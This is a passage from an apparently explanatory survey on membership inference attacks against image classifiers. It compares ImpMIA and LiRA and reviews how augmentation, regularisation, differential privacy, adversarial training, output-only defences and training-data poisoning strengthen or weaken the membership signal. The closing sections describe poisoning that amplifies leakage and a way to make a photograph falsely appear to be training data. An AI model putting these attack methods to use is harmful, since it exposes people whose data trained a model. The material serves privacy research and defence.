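When the pool held only a tenth of the training set, ImpMIA did about as well as LiRA, which found 2.98% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and 1.20% at zero. ImpMIA's advantage therefore requires a pool that contains much of the training set. The attack suits an auditor who suspects that a company trained on a particular collection and wants to know which part of it was used. Someone with a single photograph would first have to gather most of the other training images.

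Even the 100% column leaves out some of what the model trained on, because training used randomly cropped and flipped copies of each image. With the usual padding of four pixels, a 32-by-32 image has 81 possible crops in each of two orientations, or 162 versions, and the attack includes two of them. The gradients of the other versions are presumably similar enough for these two to represent them.

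Adding non-members also makes the task harder. Golbari and colleagues built a pool of 250,000 images from the 25,000 CIFAR-10 members, 25,000 CIFAR-10 non-members and 200,000 CINIC-10 images. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which allows 22 false alarms in this larger pool, ImpMIA found 3.00% of members and LiRA found 0.54%. With no false alarms allowed, ImpMIA found 0.54% of members, down from 1.41% with the 80,000-image pool.

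The rate at zero false positives changes with pool size in Golbari and colleagues' own figures, although they describe it as unaffected. This happens because a member counts toward the rate only if it scores higher than every non-member, and a larger pool contains more non-members that could score high by chance.

### Coefficients plotted against logit margin

Golbari and colleagues plotted each candidate's coefficient score against its logit margin for six CIFAR-100 classes. They call the horizontal axis the distance from the decision boundary, but it measures the difference between logits, not a distance in pixels.

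Images with margins close to zero are mostly non-members, because training raises the margins of the images it uses, while hard unseen images can still have very small margins. Almost all the members with high scores have slightly larger margins and correspond to the images "on the margin" in the theory. At still larger margins, the coefficients barely distinguish members from non-members, because easy members also have coefficients near zero.

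A distance attack relies on almost the reverse of this pattern, as in the earlier three-point example. A large coefficient identifies members that stayed fairly close to the boundary after training, so the two attacks should tend to find different members.

However, ImpMIA's fit penalises large coefficients on images with large margins. Some of the decline on the right side of the plot therefore comes from the attack's design, so the plot is not a clean test of the theory.

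### What the theory predicts and what the margin adjustments add

The theory explains why the attack can treat the weights as a sum of members' margin gradients, with non-negative coefficients that are larger for members with small margins. Golbari and colleagues added the attack's other uses of the margin to improve performance.

ImpMIA first discards misclassified images, which is the same as applying the gap attack. This step removed between 4% and 25% of the CIFAR-10 candidates. It conflicts with the theory for models trained with weight decay, in which a misclassified member has a larger coefficient than any correctly classified member. The step still helps, probably because most misclassified candidates are non-members. With it, ImpMIA found 2.76% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 2.28% without it.

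The final adjustments raise the scores of hard classes and of images with small margins. They also lower an image's score if its margin is far from the typical margin of the highest-scoring images in its class, but making that gap ten times as large lowers the score by only about 11%. Together, the adjustments raised the share of members found at zero false positives from 1.23% to 1.41%, an increase smaller than the standard error of 0.29 percentage points.

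These comparisons suggest that most of the success comes from the fit. Even without the first step, the attack found four times as many members as LiRA. A threshold on the loss, which is closely related to the margin, found only 0.02% of members. But none of the comparisons removes the fit's penalty on large margins, so the penalty's contribution is unknown.

The fit works, but this does not show that the maximum-margin theory explains why. A standard ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation, and for such networks the result of Kunin and colleagues expresses only the last layer's weights as a sum of margin gradients. ImpMIA also fits the convolutional layers, but the equation it solves does not follow from the theory for those layers.

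A less exact explanation may be closer to the truth. In any architecture, gradient descent builds the weights by adding up multiples of the training images' gradients. If the gradients at the end of training still resemble the earlier ones, members' gradients should fit the weights better than non-members', even when the weights are far from a KKT point.

The experiment on weight decay is consistent with this. For networks that are not homogeneous, the usual derivation of the equation relies on weight decay. ImpMIA found 2.93% of CIFAR-10 members without weight decay and 2.76% at the standard setting, a difference well within the standard error of 0.34 points. Buzaglo and colleagues, by contrast, found that some amounts of weight decay made it easier to reconstruct training images, and weight decay allowed them to recover images from a convolutional network.

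### Running time

ImpMIA saves computation mainly by training no models. When the setup is known, LiRA trains 256 reference models on 25,000 images each for 400 epochs, or about 2.6 billion training passes over single images. For the same pool of 50,000 images, ImpMIA computes at most 100,000 margin gradients, about as many as in four epochs of the target's training. It then fits the coefficients in about 75 blocks, which takes a lot of memory because the gradient matrices are large.

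ImpMIA saves less computation for someone who attacks many models, because it must compute new gradients and coefficients for each target, while LiRA's reference models can be reused for other targets trained the same way on images from the same pool. Newer attacks also need fewer reference models. Du, Chen and colleagues' *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* replaces the hundreds of independent reference models with a small number trained to imitate the target closely.

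## How changes in training strengthen or weaken the signal

If the membership signal arises because training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, then changing how training does this should change the signal. Researchers have run many such experiments, though usually to protect models rather than to test the explanation. More training data weakens the signal, as the experiments with 100 to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images showed. Other changes to training have less obvious effects, and some defences alter only the model's outputs.

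### Data augmentation

Data augmentation trains a model on altered copies of its images, such as shifted or mirrored versions, which in effect become members too.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained networks on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images and, in each epoch, on every shifted copy within a fixed pattern. The largest shifts totalled five pixels. Test accuracy rose from 49.7% without shifts to 58.7%, and the gap between train and test accuracy shrank. Membership attacks based on boundary distance and on confidence both became less accurate. But an attack that queried the same shifted copies and checked which ones the network classified correctly became more accurate, and it outperformed the confidence attack on the network trained without shifts.

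Augmentation moved some of the signal from the original image to the pattern across its augmented copies, which a single distance does not measure. This test was close to a worst case for privacy, because ordinary training draws shifts at random and the attack worked best when the attacker guessed their size correctly. But an attack with 1,000 random alterations per image also matched or beat the confidence attack on a stronger network trained with random flips, shifts and blanked-out squares.

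Rahmani and colleagues tested augmentation against LiRA, an attack that compares a model's confidence on each image with that of reference models. They trained each network on 30,000 CIFAR images.

| Augmentation | Train accuracy | Test accuracy | Members found at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76.55% | 19.56% |
| Blanked-out squares | 99.2% | 76.49% | 9.95% |
| Mirror images | 98.75% | 72.59% | 4.52% |
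| Random crops | 95.75% | 84.26% | 0.73% |
| All techniques, including an automatic policy | 94.94% | 89.15% | 0.18% |

The row for mirror images is the most informative, because better generalisation can't explain its result. Mirroring widened the accuracy gap from 23.5 to 26.2 points, yet LiRA found less than a quarter as many members. Perhaps training on several versions of an image leaves a weaker trace of any one version.

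The 0.18% may understate the risk somewhat, because an attacker could try reference models trained with the augmentations and others trained without them. When the target network used all the augmentations, LiRA did better with reference models that did not use them. The opposite was true when the network used only the automatic policy.

The same study also attacked one network at six points during training. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 0.16% of members when train accuracy was 86%, 8.31% when it was 97.4%, and 18.28% when it reached 100%. Most of the signal appeared late, when the network already classified nearly all its training images correctly and training was mainly increasing their margins. Stopping at 86% would have avoided almost all of the signal, but test accuracy was 68.3% then, compared with 76.8% at the end.

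### Regularisation and transfer learning

Regularisation makes a model fit individual training examples less closely. L2 regularisation penalises large weights, and dropout sets a random fraction of the weights to zero at each step. Choquette-Choo and colleagues compared these methods on networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. With most settings, even the gap attack was right at least 60% of the time, so train and test accuracy still differed by at least 20 percentage points.

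Only strong L2 regularisation and differentially private training (explained below) consistently lowered membership inference, and both greatly reduced test accuracy because the networks underfitted. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* likewise reports that its attacks worked against most defences but not heavy regularisation, which can make a model much less accurate.

Accuracy falls steeply when regularization is too strong. In tests on CIFAR-10, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* found that weight decay of 0.001 was close to ideal for both accuracy and privacy, while 0.05 reduced accuracy to 18.9%. Accuracy was 92.2% with 25% dropout, and raising dropout to 50% lowered it by another 2.2 points while adding little protection.

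Transfer learning starts from a network already trained on other data. Choquette-Choo and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, then adapted it to a small set of CIFAR-10 images. When they retrained only the last layer, no attack did better than the gap attack. This fits the explanation, since training on the new images could change only a small part of the network. Retraining every layer gave higher test accuracy but leaked more about membership.

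These results concern only the images used for adaptation. The CIFAR-100 images from the first stage were also members, but the experiment treats them as public data.

### Differential privacy

A randomised training procedure is differentially private if changing any one training record multiplies the probability of any resulting model by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to every step, so that no single example can have a large, recognisable effect on the weights.

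This definition limits every membership attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. TPR can be at most e^ε times FPR, and balanced accuracy can be at most

e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

The limit is 73.1% for ε = 1, but 99.995% for ε = 10. Choquette-Choo and colleagues used values between 10 and 250, so the formal guarantee gave almost no protection, and networks were as accurate as undefended ones only when ε was above 100. These values were high because the noise was small relative to the gradients. They clipped each image's gradient to a length of at most 2 and added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component, so the noise in the direction of one image's gradient was only half as large as that image's largest possible contribution.

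The attacks still became much weaker in practice, but the failure of known attacks does not prove that these networks protect privacy. Combining DP-SGD with transfer learning gave the best compromise, with little loss of test accuracy. Without transfer learning, dropout gave a better compromise than DP-SGD.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues also ran their attack on outliers alone, and again only strong L2 regularisation and differential privacy prevented membership inference. Other defences can therefore lower the attack's average success rate while leaving unusual images exposed.

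### Models that generalise well

Most of these networks were small or trained on little data. In 2026, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested more accurate models, each trained on about half of its dataset. One CIFAR-10 setup followed the original LiRA experiments. Another added stronger augmentation, dropout and weight decay, and a third used these too but started from a network pretrained on ImageNet.

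The loss ratio in the table is the average loss on test images divided by the average loss on training images. The last column gives precision when one image in ten is a member. For that column, the attacker aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% and had to set the threshold from reference models.

| CIFAR-10 training | Train / test accuracy | Loss ratio | Members found at 0.1% FPR | Precision |
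|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setup | 99.94% / 93.63% | 71.0 | 10.3% | 99.5% |
| Stronger regularisation | 98.78% / 94.09% | 1.88 | 2.7% | 90.9% |
| With transfer learning too | 98.70% / 97.00% | 1.36 | 0.5% | 70.8% |

On CIFAR-100, stronger regularisation reduced the share of members the attack found from 15.8% to 3.1% and lowered test accuracy by about one point. Adding transfer learning reduced the share to 2.4% and raised test accuracy to 83.56%, from 69.30% in the original setup.

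Stronger regularisation barely changed the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10. The gap attack would have been right 53.2% of the time before and 52.3% after. But the loss ratio fell by a factor of 38. LiRA's signal had therefore come mostly from extra confidence on images that the model already classified correctly, which continued growth of the margin would produce.

These results are for confidence, and the study did not measure boundary distance. Distance would probably reveal even less, because a label-only attacker has less information. DHAttack, which uses distance, was also weak against the traffic-sign models with small accuracy gaps.

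The random seed alone can change which images an attack flags. The study repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times with the same settings, again aiming for a false-positive rate of 0.001%. LiRA flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. The overall ranking of images by vulnerability was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.83 between runs. An audit of one trained model can therefore miss images that would be exposed if the owner trained it again.

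### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors, is the most direct test of the distance explanation. It pushes the decision boundary at least a fixed distance away from each training image, but does nothing similar for unseen images.

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured how well this robustness carries over to non-members. They searched for a change within the training limit that would make the network misclassify an image. For the ordinary network, they used the largest limit, 8/255 per pixel value. The last column shows the better result from two attacks, one using the network's confidence on the original image and the other its confidence on the altered image.

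| Limit in training | Test accuracy | Members that resist | Non-members that resist | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.01% | 0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| 2/255 | 93.74% | 99.99% | 82.20% | 66.5% |
| 4/255 | 91.19% | 99.89% | 70.03% | 72.4% |
| 8/255 | 87.25% | 96.08% | 46.61% | 75.7% |

The attacker's advantage over guessing grew about 3.5-fold from the first row to the last. The study does not report average distances, but the shares of resistant images can serve as a distance test with the training limit as its threshold. Calling every resistant image a member would be right 74.7% of the time in the last row, compared with 56.4% for the gap attack. In the ordinary network, every image, member or not, lay within 8/255 of the boundary, so the two groups' distances could not have differed by more than that.

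This is good evidence that pushing the boundary away from members creates a distance signal, but the same rule would wrongly flag 46.61% of non-members, so it is weak evidence of whether any single image is a member.

Other results from Song and colleagues point to the push as the cause. The attack was right 67.2% of the time when they applied adversarial training to half of the images, and 72.2% of the time when they applied it to three quarters. They also removed 60 training images, ten at a time, and retrained. The network's confidence on the removed images changed more with adversarial training than with ordinary training, so each image had a larger effect on the model.

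A search can miss a nearby boundary point, but some training methods allow proofs that no such point exists within the limit. With one of these methods, Song and colleagues proved this for 89.58% of members and 36.77% of non-members in a set of face photographs. The difference in distance is therefore unlikely to come from poor searches, although a proof can also fail for an image that is far from the boundary.

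The signal disappeared when the network failed to fit its training images. On Fashion-MNIST, one provably robust network classified only 75.13% of its training images correctly, and no attack on it exceeded 50.6% accuracy. The signal also weakened when robustness carried over better to unseen images. On the face photographs, an extra penalty raised the share of resistant non-members from 77.63% to 88.52%, and attack accuracy fell from 68.8% to 63.1%.

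Szyller and colleagues found an apparently opposite result, in which adversarial training prevented dataset inference from detecting a stolen training set. However, their scoring network was trained on distances from an ordinary model and may not have generalised to those from a robust one. OSLO had a similar problem until Peng and colleagues also trained its reference models adversarially.

### Defences that change only the answers

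MemGuard adds noise to a model's confidences to fool a membership classifier, but it never changes which class has the highest confidence. The predicted label therefore stays the same for every possible image, so the decision boundary and each image's distance to it don't change.

On CIFAR-100, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found that the boundary-distance attack was right 88.0% of the time both with and without MemGuard, although MemGuard defeated the confidence attack. On MNIST, MemGuard lowered the confidence attack's accuracy from 55.7% to 50.0%, while the boundary-distance attack's accuracy stayed at 57.8%.

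Since confidence scores include the predicted label, a confidence attack should never do much worse than the gap attack, which had 53.2% accuracy on that MNIST model. An accuracy of 50.0% therefore shows that the attack was badly adapted, not that the model is private. Choquette-Choo and colleagues explain that earlier researchers had tuned their attacks on models without MemGuard. They recommend routinely checking any defence with the gap attack.

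Adversarial regularisation, which trains the classifier alongside a membership attacker that it learns to fool, had a related problem. The confidence attack came within three points of chance, but label-only attacks did much better because the gap between training and test accuracy had hardly shrunk. The defence had some effect on distance, since no label-only attack beat the gap attack by more than three points. Test accuracy ranged from 20% to 45%, depending on the strength of the defence.

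In *LDL*, Rajabi, Sahabandu and colleagues (2022) designed a defence specifically against attacks that use predicted labels to estimate distance to the decision boundary. For each query, LDL adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, averages the model's outputs and returns the label with the highest average, so the model doesn't need retraining. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and faces, LDL reduced the HopSkipJump attack's success to about that of the gap attack. An attacker who did not know the true labels did no better than chance.

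The LDL paper describes the defense as surrounding each image with a sphere in which the label stays constant. No fixed radius can work for every image, because a chain of overlapping spheres would then give the whole pixel space one label. For a linear classifier, LDL's averaging over added noise would not move the boundary, since the noise raises the score as often as it lowers it. In a deep network, the same averaging can smooth away small bends in the boundary. If LDL removes the difference between members and non-members, much of that difference must lie in those bends.

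The defence lowers the model's accuracy, and stronger noise lowers it further. It can even help the gap attack. On location records, which have yes-or-no features, LDL left accuracy on members at 98.5% but cut accuracy on non-members from 55% to 15.5%. Rajabi and colleagues report that their distance attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 80.25%. But the gap attack's success rate would have risen from 72.5% to 91.5%, so the defended model was almost as exposed as before.

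LDL has no formal guarantee and was tested only against attacks that use one threshold for all images. OSLO and DHAttack, which use a separate standard for each image, appeared later. Some of the researchers who developed LDL have since combined randomisation with transfer learning, which also weakens label-only attacks, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*.

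### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can add examples to the training set can strengthen the signal for a chosen image. *Truth Serum* (2022) does this by adding copies of the image with a wrong label. With eight copies, or 0.03% of the training set, the share of targeted members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rose from 7% to 59% on CIFAR-10 and from 22% to 69% on CIFAR-100.

Adding mislabelled copies of an image to the training set makes the image's membership easier to infer. Suppose a network can fit one image freely, and the training set contains that image eight times with the wrong label and once with the right one. The loss is lowest when the network's confidence in the true class is 1/9. If the correctly labelled copy is missing, training pushes that confidence towards zero. The network would have classified an easy image correctly even without training on it, but after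 the poisoning its confidence in the true class depends on whether that single correctly labelled copy was in the training set.

The true positive rate of 59% is 590 times the false positive rate of 0.1%, far above the factor of 171 needed for 95% precision when one image in ten is a member. Tests on clean training sets can therefore greatly underestimate what an active attacker could learn.

Eight copies would be too many for a distance attack. In the calculation, the network gives the wrong label whether or not the image is a member, so the distance counts as zero either way. A label-only attacker needs enough poison to change the label when the image is missing from the training set, but not so much that the label also changes when the image is present. *Chameleon* (2023) adapts its poisoning to models that reveal only labels. It describes success at low false-positive rates without poisoning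 as an open problem, which OSLO and DHAttack have since partly solved.

Poisoning can also make a membership test wrong. In *What Really is a Member?*, Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues (2025) replaced some of a language model's training texts so that tests misclassified a target text whose true membership had not changed. Several existing tests did far worse than guessing, and replacing a single text was enough to make a member look like a non-member. The paper also proves a trade-off between a test's accuracy on clean data and its robustness to such changes.

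Their experiments do not cover images, but a similar false positive is easy to construct for a distance attack. Someone who wants to accuse a company of using a photograph could publish a slightly altered copy and wait for the company to collect it. Boundary distance cannot distinguish two sufficiently similar images with the same label, so the original would look like a member even though the company never had it. A large distance is therefore evidence that the model trained on the image or a near copy, but if outsiders can add to the training data, it does not show who added that image.
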